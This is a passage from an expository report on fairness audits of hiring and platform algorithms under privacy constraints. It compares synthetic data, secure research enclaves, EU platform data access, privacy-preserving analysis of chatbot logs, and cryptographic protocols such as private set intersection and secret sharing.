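Researchers tested several synthetic data generators on nearly 490,000 American survey records, which included about ten times as many White people as Black people. For each group, they measured the share of synthetic records that would have to change for two-column tables to match those made from the real records. With AIM, the most accurate generator, the average was 2.9% for White men and 8.6% for Black men at ε = 1. Without any privacy noise, the figures were 3.2% and 12.0%, so noise was not the main cause of the gap.

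Fitting a separate model to each group can help. Without noise, it reduced AIM's error for Black men from 12.0% to 3.0%, but at ε = 1 the error fell only from 8.6% to 8.1%. Andrey and colleagues' data included tens of thousands of Black people, but a separate model for group C would have to learn every pattern from 50 people.

Generating more artificial records doesn't solve this problem. If the company generated a million applicants, about 5,000 of them in group C, the usual formula would give C's selection rate a standard error of only 0.5 points. But all of the generator's information about group C would still come from 50 real people, whose selection rate has a standard error of 5.4 points.

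### More favourable studies

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, conclude that synthetic data generally preserve fairness properties with reasonable accuracy. They compared six fairness measures on real data and on synthetic data generated with MST at ε = 1, and found an average difference below 0.1 for every model. This standard is lenient, because the real gap in selection rates between groups A and B in the hiring file is only 0.06, and a synthetic file with no gap would still meet it.

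The detailed results are less encouraging. In one test, a model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates that differed by 19.3 percentage points on the real data but 1.1 points on the synthetic data. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the gap in false positive rates was 2.5 points on the real data and 8.0 on the synthetic data. An auditor therefore can't assume that synthetic data will understate a disparity.

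Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness*, had better results with a generator called MWEM PGM. They report that models behaved very similarly in accuracy and fairness on its synthetic data and on real data. But their COMPAS data had only three characteristics besides race and the outcome, so the generator had few relationships to preserve. They also chose data in which the disadvantaged groups were not necessarily rare.

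*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) describes synthetic data designed specifically for audits. The auditor tells the company which sensitive attribute to test and how many records it wants. The company runs its model on real people, adds the predictions to their records and fits a generator to the result. The generator must preserve the relationships between the attribute, the true outcome and the prediction. In the example with two types of job, this would keep the link between group and decision that MST dropped.

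On two datasets used to predict incomes, this method estimated disparities between men and women much more accurately than testing the model on random combinations of characteristics. That is a weak comparison, since many random combinations would describe implausible people. Most of the tests also used ε = 10 and large groups, and accuracy fell with stronger privacy protection.

If the company already knows which table the auditor needs, it can publish that table with noise, and at ε = 1 the noise would barely change B's selection rate. The synthetic records in P2NIA may be useful for other questions, but they are accurate on the main one because they preserve the same table. P2NIA also relies on the company to label the records and fit the generator honestly.

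*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) addresses the case in which a company has no data on race. The researchers combined the company's records with outside data, such as a census, to create artificial people with both sets of characteristics, then ran the model on them. The resulting fairness metrics were close to those from real data. But neither source shows how race relates to facts that only the company records, such as an applicant's answers on a form. The researchers have to infer those relationships from characteristics that appear in both sources, and if they infer them incorrectly, the audit will be wrong.

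### What an auditor can use synthetic data for

Synthetic data work well for writing and testing code. The hiring auditor could use an artificial file to learn what the columns contain, fix errors and test the whole analysis before anyone runs it on the real records. The file doesn't need realistic disparities for this, so the company could fill each column independently and leave out rare values, which would reveal very little about any applicant.

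An artificial file can also help with planning if it preserves the approximate size of each group. The auditor would see that group C has only about 50 members and could combine several years of data or leave out the breakdown by job family. With a validation server, this preparation would use none of the budget for protected results, so the auditor could use all of it on one table from the real data. At ε = 1, noise would typically change C's selection rate by 2.4 points, whereas the generator in the example was wrong by 10.

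Synthetic data are much less suitable for measuring a disparity, especially in a small group, or for searching for one that nobody expected. Parity in a synthetic file is not enough to clear the company, and an apparent disparity also needs checking against real records. An auditor can rely on a parity metric from synthetic data only if someone has compared it with the real one, and at that point the auditor could use a protected version of the real figure instead.

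The same comparison could help a company show that synthetic data would not be enough, which is a condition the EU AI Act sets for using sensitive data. A company that already lawfully holds the sensitive attribute would calculate the parity metrics on both its real and synthetic records. If the disparity appears in the real records but not the synthetic ones, the company has a good argument that it needs the real data.

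Zaccour and colleagues conclude in their plain-language summary that synthetic data are "not the answer" for audits. They recommend published statistics, tools for remote analysis and secure access to real records.

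## Secure enclaves: bringing the auditor to the data

Agencies also let some approved outsiders analyse the real records, or microdata, in a secure enclave, a controlled physical or remote environment that only checked results can leave. Inside an enclave, the hiring auditor would see that the model selected exactly 9 of the 50 applicants in group C. The auditor could also look at each job family, or search for the question on the form that lowers group B's selection rate, without using up a privacy budget. But agencies designed their enclaves for research, and some of their rules would stop an auditor from publishing evidence of discrimination or naming the company responsible.

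### The American research data centers

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers have more than 30 locations, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks. They give researchers access to confidential data from the Census Bureau and several other agencies.

A researcher first discusses a short outline with a centre's administrator and then writes a full proposal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) require the proposal to include the planned equations, the expected sample sizes and the results the researcher hopes to publish. At least two subject experts review it, along with staff who assess policy, disclosure risk and data availability. This review takes at most 12 weeks, according to the Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, but other agencies that supplied the data may need longer.

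Each team member who will use the data then needs Special Sworn Status, which involves fingerprints, a background investigation and an interview. This takes at least three to four months. Applicants must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years and belong to an American institution. They swear to protect the data for life and face the same penalties as the Bureau's own staff. FSRDC's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) lists the maximum penalty as a $250,000 fine, five years in prison, or both.

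The researcher works in a locked room, on a computer that has no hard drive and connects to the Bureau's servers. There is no internet access, and laptops and USB drives are forbidden. Researchers may not let anyone else in, even a security guard or a colleague who has forgotten a badge, and they may not take out handwritten notes. Some experienced researchers can work remotely, but not with tax data.

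Staff must check results before they leave the enclave, which usually takes about six weeks. The researcher submits the results with a description of the people behind each estimate. Staff look for small counts and for differencing, where subtracting one result from another reveals information about a smaller group. If one average covers 127 people and another covers 75 of them, staff also examine the remaining 52, whom the Bureau calls an implicit sample. In the hiring audit, an applicant who withdrew after the first report would create an implicit sample of one, so staff would probably refuse to release the second report.

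The Bureau counts everything a project has released, so an auditor cannot avoid extra review by splitting a large request into small ones. Extra review begins at more than 5,000 estimates from a sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people. A separate analysis of group C would therefore need extra review as soon as the auditor asked for a second number.

Together, these steps take seven or eight months, not counting the analysis. The Census Bureau does not charge researchers directly, but the centres may. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* (2025), the National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 for sworn status. Auditors running an American version of the DUO audit would also have to pay the Bureau at least $25,000 per dataset to match the company's applicants to the Bureau's records.

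### The British service

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, which had 868 current projects in July 2026. Its entry requirements are lighter. Researchers need either a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics or three years of quantitative research experience, and they must pass a test after a free course. ONS accredits them for five years, and their names normally appear on a public register. Unlawfully disclosing personal information can lead to two years in prison.

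Researchers can apply for accreditation and project approval at the same time. According to ONS, in the year to September 2026 the median project took 50 working days to get approved and the median wait for the data was another 17, a little over three months in total. Some projects allow access from an office or home, while others require a visit to a safe room.

Researchers may train models inside the service, but they may not bring model files in or take them out. For an AI audit, the hiring company would therefore have to supply its model's decisions as a column in the data. The auditor could measure the disparity in those decisions but could not change an applicant's postcode and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes.

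ONS's quarterly figures cover waiting times and project numbers but not breaches. A company that set up an enclave for auditors could publish all three. Applicants would then have some evidence, beyond the company's assurance, that their data are secure.

### The Five Safes

ONS organises its protections under five headings, known as the Five Safes. Its staff developed the framework in the early 2000s, and data services in several countries have adopted it. Each heading raises a different question when the user is an auditor:

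| Element | ONS's requirement | Application to the hiring audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Trained and accredited researchers | The auditor accepts training and penalties, and someone other than the company decides who qualifies |
| Safe projects | Ethical research that benefits the public | Looking for discrimination counts as a public benefit, even if the result harms the company |
| Safe settings | Secure technology and approved locations | The auditor works where the company cannot watch the analysis |
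| Safe data | De-identified records | The company removes names and exact addresses but keeps what the auditor needs to explain a disparity |
| Safe outputs | Results that cannot identify the people in the data | Checkers protect the applicants, not the company's reputation |

De-identification is difficult here because a detail that identifies applicants may also cause the disparity. If the hiring model reads names, an auditor who cannot see them cannot tell whether the model penalises names common in group B. The company could replace each name with the probability that its bearer belongs to each group. That would help the auditor test for an effect but introduce the errors of proxy estimates.

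Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts have criticised the Five Safes framework for giving no preference to strong technical protections and for treating the risk of disclosure as fixed. Its defenders answer that it is a way of organising decisions, not a standard that a service can pass or fail. This is reasonable, but it means a company could describe almost any arrangement in the framework's terms, so the auditor and the public need to know the actual rules, especially those for outputs. The criticism about fixed risk also matters for audits, because a table that is safe today may expose someone when combined with next year's.

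### What the auditor could take out

ONS checks outputs against a minimum count of 10 unless the owner of the data has chosen another, and group C's nine selections fall one short. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) uses the same minimum for most of the department's data. It also requires researchers who withhold a count to change the total to the sum of the remaining figures. Under this rule, group C would appear with 41 rejections and 41 applicants in total. A reader who overlooked the note about the missing figure would think that the model had rejected everyone. A reader who knew from elsewhere that 10,000 people had applied could work out the missing nine.

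The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Methods Handbook* has a looser minimum, requiring at least three people behind a count, so group C's nine selections pass. But its reporting rules are stricter, since researchers must report any count below 15 as "N < 15" and leave out the rates and ratios based on it. They would also round the group's 50 applicants to the nearest ten. Readers could then rule out very little, because group C's selection rate could be as high as 31% (14 of 45 applicants), which is higher than group A's.

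Rounding could change the result for group B. Counts from 100 to 999 are rounded to the nearest 50, so B's 228 selections become 250 while its 950 applicants stay the same. B's rate becomes 26.3%, and its ratio to group A's rate rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The handbook also lets researchers calculate a rate from the exact counts if they report fewer digits, which gives 24% and the correct ratio of 0.80. An auditor should choose this method in advance, because a company that could choose afterwards would prefer the rounded counts, which give the higher ratio.

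A count of zero can reveal that the model rejected every group C applicant in a job family. The Census Bureau nevertheless does not regard zeros as a disclosure risk, and the Department for Education normally allows them. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the policy of a British research service, prohibits every count below 10, including zero. This protects those applicants better but hides what might be the clearest sign of discrimination in the table.

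Most British enclaves will consider exceptions. According to *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, a researcher can ask to release a figure that breaks the usual rule if it is important, the request is exceptional and the figure does not disclose anything about an individual. The researcher has to prove this, and the checker makes the final decision. The auditor would have a good case for group C's 9 of 50. Removing one applicant hardly changes what a reader can infer about her, and without the figure the audit can't report its widest gap. The checker would still have to make sure that nobody could learn about an individual by subtracting the figure from an earlier result.

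At ONS, however, an output below the minimum also needs permission from the data owner. In a hiring audit, the owner is the company, which may have its own reasons for refusing. In an enclave for audits, a checker who does not answer to the company should make this decision.

The auditor could also release a conclusion without the number. The Census Bureau offers a faster review for results that give only the direction of a difference and whether it is statistically significant. This would work well for group B, whose rate is about four standard errors below A's. For group C, the gap is significant under one of the two textbook intervals but not the other, so the auditor would have to choose the test before seeing the data. It would be more useful to report that C's ratio is below four-fifths. That statement would need a full review because it concerns the size of the gap, but readers could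 infer from it only that the model selected at most 11 of the 50.

Auditors could also add noise to their results, because research in the centres is exempt from the Commerce Department's ban and the Census Bureau does not require rounding for results protected by noise. Even with noise at ε = 1, group C's selection rate would be much more informative than "N < 15".

The auditor might still be unable to name the company. Researchers who use British data under the Digital Economy Act may not identify institutions in their results, because the rules protect organisations as well as people. In the American centres, even revealing that a business is in the data counts as a disclosure. These rules make sense for a survey that businesses answered in confidence, but in an audit, the public could learn that an employer had discriminated but not which one.

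### Criticisms and reforms

Long waits are a greater problem for auditors than for most researchers. A study of wages in 2020 loses little if it appears a year late, but a company may have replaced its hiring model several times by then. Checking results properly takes people some time, but ONS has tried to reduce the delay by introducing a single level of clearance for outputs, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* sorts results into classes and gives rules for each, so that checkers do not have to work out how to assess every new table.

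Access is also unequal. A researcher at a university with its own centre may have free access on campus, while someone at a small organisation may have to travel and pay fees. America's DataHub Consortium's *FSRDC Access Topic* (2023) describes a pilot project to find out what users outside the leading research universities need and how to fund their access. Demand may grow faster than these efforts. Jarosz and colleagues expect more researchers to turn to the centres as the ban on noise leaves public data less detailed, and report worries about cost and bottlenecks at smaller institutions.

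Another criticism is that the Census Bureau restricts the purpose of the research. Outsiders may use its records only because the law lets it take on temporary staff to help with its work, so every project must offer the Bureau at least one of 13 kinds of benefit, such as better data or new population estimates. The handbook states that the Bureau uses sworn researchers "to further its agenda". The Bureau may also turn down sensitive topics, and it prohibits legal, regulatory and commercial uses.

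Researchers can often meet the benefit requirement, since the criteria are broad and include evaluating the quality of the data. The ban on legal and regulatory uses protects the people in the records, who answered on the understanding that nobody would use their answers against them. But it also excludes an auditor who wants to show that one company broke the law. A bias audit needs an enclave whose rules permit that purpose from the start.

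Auditors who rely on an agency's enclave can also lose access when the agency changes its plans. NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) reports that the National Center for Education Statistics has stopped accepting applications and that the IRS has postponed a research programme. In Britain, ONS's *Important update on the Future of the Secure Research Service* announces that the service will continue indefinitely and that the newer one once intended to replace it is closed to new outside research.

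### Access to platform data in Europe

The European Union has created a right of access to data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not the data holder benefits. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) describes three routes under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Authorities can demand data, vetted researchers can request data that are not public, and platforms must give researchers public data in real time.

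Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU. These risks include threats to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Researchers apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the platform's home country makes the final decision, and for many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland. A platform can ask for a request to be changed if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative.

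Detailed rules, known as a delegated act, came into force on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). The coordinator decides how the researcher gets the data and can require a secure processing environment, which Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025) describes as a physical or virtual space with the means to ensure compliance with EU law. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, platforms must also supply descriptions of the data's structure and logs of changes. Good documentation might have helped researchers notice sooner that Facebook's URLs dataset left out about half of its American users.

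On the public-data route, a platform judges the applications itself and can use that power to obstruct access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for such obstruction. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked researchers from collecting posts automatically. The Commission decided that platforms may not restrict research through pricing, and may not reject researchers because of their affiliation or location. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a compliance plan.

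The law would not help with the hiring audit, because a company with 10,000 applicants is far too small. LinkedIn is large enough, so a university team could ask for data on how it shows job advertisements to different groups. A commercial audit firm could not use the vetted route.

### Archives and remote queries

A platform can also let an outside archive handle applications. Meta does this for its Content Library, a collection of public posts from its social networks. Researchers can analyse the posts in a virtual enclave run by ICPSR, a social science archive at the University of Michigan, which reviews the applications. Meta therefore can't reject a researcher whose questions it dislikes, but it still decides what goes into the library. ICPSR also holds data from a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election.

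Other systems run the researcher's code on the data without giving the researcher direct access. Beers and Toner describe a trial with the French video platform Dailymotion, which used software from the non-profit OpenMined. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave researchers artificial data to use while writing their program. The company then reviewed the program and ran it on the real data. The researchers found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

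Because the researchers never saw the records, the trial avoided the long legal review that usually precedes access. But they could not browse the data for mistakes or unexpected patterns, and Dailymotion could refuse any question. The software can also work with trusted execution environments, which hide the auditor's test questions from the company. Some AI laboratories have gone further and let outside evaluators work inside the company.

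### Conversation logs

Beers and Toner suggest that the system used at Dailymotion could also analyse a chatbot's logs. An auditor may want to check whether the chatbot gives job seekers from one group less ambitious advice than it gives others. The evidence is in the wording of the answers, and often only the users' own words reveal which group they belong to. Logs are harder to protect than hiring records because an agency can round an age or merge two types of job, but these methods don't work on free text, such as a paragraph about someone's divorce.

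Even with names and phone numbers deleted, the rest of a text may identify its writer. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, replacing each person's name with a number. Reporters at The New York Times identified one of them, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, partly from her searches for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. People often tell a chatbot much more than they would type into a search engine.

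The same issue later arose in a copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. OpenAI proposed a de-identified sample of 20 million conversations, but then offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the entire sample, and in January 2026 a district judge upheld the order. The judges considered users' privacy adequately protected because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of stored logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the data.

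The publishers' request made statistical sense. Calculating how often a chatbot does something requires also counting the conversations in which it doesn't, and a search by OpenAI would have found only what its search terms covered. A bias auditor needs ordinary conversations for the same reasons. But the users had no say, and a court can't undo a leak, even if it can punish one. An enclave would let an auditor read the same sample without receiving a copy that someone could lose or steal.

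Anthropic's Clio system analyzes conversations without showing them to people. As Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, a language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software groups similar conversations, and a model summarizes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. The system discards groups that are too small, and a model checks the remaining summaries for anything that might identify someone. Analysts see only the summaries that pass and the size of each group. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reproduced the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

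Later systems have added other protections. For a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI had software classify the messages so the researchers did not have to read them. To compare users' jobs with their messages, the researchers used a restricted environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. Researchers at Google have proposed Urania, which produces summaries similar to Clio's but with a differential privacy guarantee. Clio has no such guarantee and relies on its models to identify private information.

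Summaries of this kind suit questions about what many people do, but they are much less reliable for finding discrimination. If the hiring company's chatbot had spoken to every applicant, a 100-person minimum would exclude group C entirely. If the chatbot encouraged applicants from group A to try for senior posts and those from group B to start lower, a summary might miss the difference and describe both sets of conversations as "career advice".

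An auditor would do better to ask a narrow question, such as whether each answer recommended a senior post. A model could classify the answers and return a count for each group, and the company could add noise to the counts as it would to any other table. The classifier would need checking, because if it made more errors on one group's way of writing, it could create a disparity or hide one. The auditor could read a few hundred conversations from each group inside an enclave and compare their own classifications with the model's. Group C has only 50 applicants, so the auditor would read all of their conversations.

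## Computing on data that neither side can read

In an enclave, the auditor still reads real records. In the DUO audit, nobody outside Statistics Netherlands saw the students' origins, but the agency received a list of the students whom DUO had suspected. Cryptography lets two organisations combine their records without showing them to each other. For example, an agency that knows applicants' demographic groups and a company that knows its hiring decisions can run a joint calculation on encrypted data and learn only totals.

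This gives input privacy, which means hiding the data from those who compute on them, but not output privacy, which means stopping the result from revealing individuals. Encryption hides each applicant's record during the calculation, but the result for group C is still 9 selections out of 50, so anyone whom that result would expose without encryption is still exposed.

### Matching two lists without showing them

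xD, an emerging-technology team at the US Census Bureau, has built a demonstration of such an audit. xD's *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025) describes how another government agency could test its model on demographic groups without collecting demographic data itself. The team used open-source software from Google that performs a private set intersection with a sum. The software counts the people who appear on both of two lists and adds up a number attached to each of them, without showing either side who they are.

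In the hiring audit, the agency would enter a list of everyone it records as belonging to group C. The company would enter its 10,000 applicants, with a 1 for each person the model selected and a 0 for everyone else. The calculation then takes five steps:

1. The agency scrambles each person's identifier, such as a social security number, with a secret key and sends the scrambled list to the company.
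2. The company scrambles that list again with its own key, shuffles it and returns it. It also sends its own list, scrambled once, with an encrypted 1 or 0 beside each entry.
3. The agency scrambles the company's list with its key. Both lists now have both layers of scrambling, so a person who appears on both has the same code on each. The agency counts 50 matches.
4. The agency adds up the encrypted 1s and 0s of those 50 people without decrypting them, and sends the encrypted total to the company.
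5. The company decrypts the total, which is 9.

The matching works because the order in which the keys are applied makes no difference. Suppose an applicant's identifier is 5, the agency's key is 3 and the company's key is 7. To scramble a number, each side raises it to the power of its key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. If the agency goes first, it turns 5 into 10, and the company turns 10 into 14. If the company goes first, it turns 5 into 17, and the agency turns 17 into 14. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly reverse the scrambling without the key.

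The addition relies on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. With the additive kind, anyone can combine an encrypted *x* and an encrypted *y* into an encrypted *x* + *y*, but only the holder of the key can read the sum.

xD calls the number of matches N and the total K. Both sides learn N, but only the model's owner learns K. In xD's version, a 1 meant that the model had made a correct prediction, so K/N was its accuracy for the group. In the hiring audit, K/N is group C's selection rate, 9/50 or 18%. Repeating the calculation with the agency's lists for A and B would fill in the rest of the hiring table. Both sides need reliable identifiers, because a mistyped number would silently drop an applicant from the count.

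### What exact totals give away

If one rejected applicant from group C withdraws and the two sides repeat the calculation, they get 49 and 9. Differencing therefore works as well here as on published tables. *Enabling Third-Party Audits of Algorithmic Systems with Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Walton and Lazovich, 2024), a presentation by two members of xD, lists "privacy attacks" and the amount of computing required as the disadvantages of this method. Its advantage is that the answer is exact.

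The company could also cheat, because the agency can't read the values it receives. Suppose the company gives three applicants the values 1, 2 and 4 and everyone else 0. A total of 5 would reveal that the first and third belong to group C and the second does not, since no other combination adds up to 5. By continuing with 8, 16 and so on, the company could expose many more people in a single run. To prevent this, the agency would need proof that every encrypted value is a 0 or a 1.

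Adding noise before anyone decrypts the totals would also provide output privacy. The company could attach two encrypted values to each applicant, one for selection and one for rejection. The agency would sum each set of values, add an encrypted random number to each total and keep the number of matches to itself. At ε = 1, the typical error in group C's rate would be 2.4 points, the same as in an ordinary noisy table. The agency would still learn that exactly 50 members of group C had applied.

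xD's long-term idea is a service it calls "Demographic Disparities as a Service", in which trusted partners would bring encrypted data to an agency such as the Census Bureau. In January 2025 the team had only a demonstration on public data, which it described as a first step. A real service would have to limit the number of totals each partner could request. The Commerce Department's ban on noise has since removed the most obvious protection for any results the Bureau publishes.

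### LinkedIn's race estimates

LinkedIn uses a more elaborate system on real members. Only about 6% of its US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). The company first tried to correct statistically for who had answered. This gave the right direction of a disparity but not a reliable estimate of its size. LinkedIn now combines the survey answers with BISG estimates, so each member counts partly towards every group.

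Before each calculation, the system randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers to another of the six racial categories. This protects each answer at ε = 4.5, which is weak on its own because one person's answer can make a result up to 90 times more likely. The system also slightly lowers the most confident race estimates so that nobody can identify the survey answers by their near-certain probabilities.

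Two teams then take the roles of the agency and the company. The responsible AI team has the race probabilities, and the product team has the results of the system under test. They match members by double scrambling and delete the identifiers. The responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted result by the probability that the member belongs to a group and adds up the products.

| | Responsible AI team | Product team |
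|---|---|---|
| Race probabilities | Sees them, but without identities after the matching | Sees only encrypted values |
| Each member's result | Sees only encrypted values | Sees it |
| Final figure for each group | Sees it only if the teams choose that option | Normally sees it |

Additive homomorphic encryption doesn't support division, so the product team has to decrypt a group's total and its size and divide them itself. To hide both numbers, the responsible AI team first multiplies them by the same secret number. If group B had 228 selections from 950 applicants and the secret number were 7, the product team would see 1,596 and 6,650, which still give 24%. This method hides less about a small group. The fraction 9/50 can't be simplified, so an exact rate of 18% would show that group C's size was a multiple of 50. LinkedIn's fractional probabilities make this kind of inference harder.

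The responsible AI team can also keep the final figure to itself, which would suit an outside auditor who doesn't want to rely on the company's report. In the hiring audit, the agency could add a secret number, say 1,000, to group C's encrypted total. The company would decrypt the sum and return 1,009 without learning the true total, and the agency would subtract 1,000 to get 9. But a dishonest company could return 1,012 instead. The agency would then calculate 12 selections, and C's ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

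Osoba and colleagues checked the encrypted arithmetic on 40,000 artificial searches with known differences between neighbouring ranks. The results were within 0.0003 of the true values, so the encryption barely affects accuracy. The race estimates are a bigger source of error. The researchers compared these estimates with survey answers and found them informative but imperfect, though the people who answer the survey differ from those who don't.

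LinkedIn has published results for two ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either. These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they sound, because LinkedIn looks for confidence intervals that don't overlap, and two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant. The intervals also don't account for errors in the race estimates, which can make a disparity look smaller than it is. In one of the tests, every group's recommendations scored below 80% of the average for the system's full test data. This is probably because LinkedIn had to leave out members abroad and in some US states, so the people it tested were not typical of the system's users.

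The whole system runs inside LinkedIn, which has its members' names and locations and could calculate the same race estimates without any encryption. The protocol limits what each team can see and what an intruder could steal, but it doesn't protect members from LinkedIn itself, and outsiders can't check the results. The company relies mainly on internal rules to guard against differencing, such as legal approval, minimum group sizes and bans on certain measurements. An outside auditor could use the same mathematics if an independent agency took over the responsible AI team's role.

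Setting this up would take skilled staff. Osoba and colleagues report that the hardest part was testing the communication between the two sides, which cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable program with one party.

### Meta's system and its reviewer

Meta also estimates race with BISG, but an outside firm has checked its figures. In June 2022 the US government accused the company of discriminating through the algorithms that determined who saw housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled, paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to develop what became its Variance Reduction System.

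*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) describes how Meta's system works. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, Meta compares the make-up of that audience with that of everyone the advertiser wanted to reach. It then adjusts who sees the advertisement next to bring the two closer. Meta adds differentially private noise to its totals by race, which protects the output, while LinkedIn mainly protects the inputs. Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023.

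The reviewer was the consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers housing advertisements from May to August 2024. One target was that, for at least 80.1% of the advertisements shown at least 300 times, the difference in racial make-up between the actual and eligible audiences would be 10% or less. Meta reached 83.8%, and Guidehouse got the same figure when it repeated the calculation.

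That agreement confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the records behind it, because Guidehouse received only totals for each advertisement. Guidehouse had to create artificial data to test the rest of the method. Those tests showed that the results depended on Meta's rule for assigning people to racial groups, which required a BISG probability of at least 50%.

When added noise made a count negative, Meta replaced it with zero, as the Census Bureau does. Guidehouse found that this could make small audiences look more similar than they were and so raise the compliance figure. It considered the practice reasonable and concluded that Meta had still met its targets.

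A company can meet such a target without helping anyone. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that "leveling down" would satisfy it. Meta could show a housing advertisement to fewer people in the group that saw it most, instead of to more people in the other groups. An auditor who sees only the difference between groups can't tell which happened, so the totals should include the number of people the advertisement reached in each group.

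It is unclear whether the system still operates. The Justice Department said court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026. Its page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest from October 2024.

### Splitting each answer in two

In the protocol that He and colleagues designed with the job platform InfoJobs, a trusted third party, such as a research centre or charity, asks applicants for their sensitive attributes. It splits each answer into two random-looking numbers called secret shares, keeps one, sends the other to the company and deletes the original. The two organisations then calculate parity metrics from the shares. This is a form of multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

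A small example uses 1 for applicants in group C and 0 for everyone else. For each applicant, the third party draws a random digit as the company's share. It chooses its own share so that the sum of the two ends in the right digit:

| Applicant | In group C? | Company's share | Third party's share | Last digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 9 | 2 | 1 |
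| Total | 2 applicants | 16 | 16 | 2 |

Neither column alone reveals anyone's group. But the two totals add up to 32, which ends in 2, so two of the three applicants belong to C. Real systems use a much larger range of numbers so they can count beyond nine. Counting how many members of C the company selected is harder because the company's decisions are secret too, so the two computers have to exchange more masked numbers.

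InfoJobs tried the protocol on 1.78 million applications from about 688,000 people, and the whole process took about 46 minutes on a cluster of computers. One data scientist spent about five months building the system, with some help from colleagues. The computation is therefore fast enough for a monthly or yearly audit, even of a large platform.

The trial left out the most difficult parts, which are finding an independent third party and persuading people to reveal their ethnicity. InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender, which its users had already provided. The protocol also assumes that both sides follow the rules and never collude, because together they could recover every answer. Separate organisations have used multi-party computation elsewhere. One example, given by He and colleagues, is the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which measures pay gaps by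 gender and race without seeing each participant's private data.

He and colleagues prefer this method to differential privacy because it adds no noise, which matters when few people apply for a job. But an exact result for a small group is also the easiest to use for differencing.

### Whether applicants would take part

Encryption can't help an audit if applicants refuse to answer. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe and analysed 795 of the responses. Participants rated possible features of such a protocol on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted into average scores from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable):

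| Feature | Options and average scores |
|---|---|
| Protection | Anonymised and encrypted: 76; also split between organisations: 86 |
| Who stores the data | Research centre: 77; non-profit: 73; specialised company: 57 |
| Who monitors fairness | Auditors and regulators: 74; makers of the hiring system: 64 |
| Payment | None: 40; $1: 59; $5: 80 |

Splitting the data made the protocol more acceptable, but the choice of organisation and the payment mattered more. Participants put the method of protection first and payment last when they ranked the features directly, but payment influenced them most when they chose between complete proposals. People may care less about the cryptography in practice than they believe. Payment also creates a legal difficulty in Europe, where consent has to be free of pressure.

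Participants were also more willing to share their data when the monitors asked for more of it. Willingness scored 67 for demographic data alone and 75 when the request also included qualifications and hiring decisions. The researchers suggest that people saw the larger request as more useful for fairness. If so, an auditor who asks only for the minimum should explain why that is enough.

Nobody in the survey handed over sensitive data for an audit, so these scores are not response rates. The researchers had first explained the protocol and made participants pass a short test on it, and about three-quarters of the participants had a university education. Real applicants might skip the explanation and refuse to share their data.

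The protocol can't correct for those refusals. If successful applicants answer more readily than rejected ones, group C's measured selection rate will be too high, just as in an ordinary survey.

### Trusted hardware and proofs

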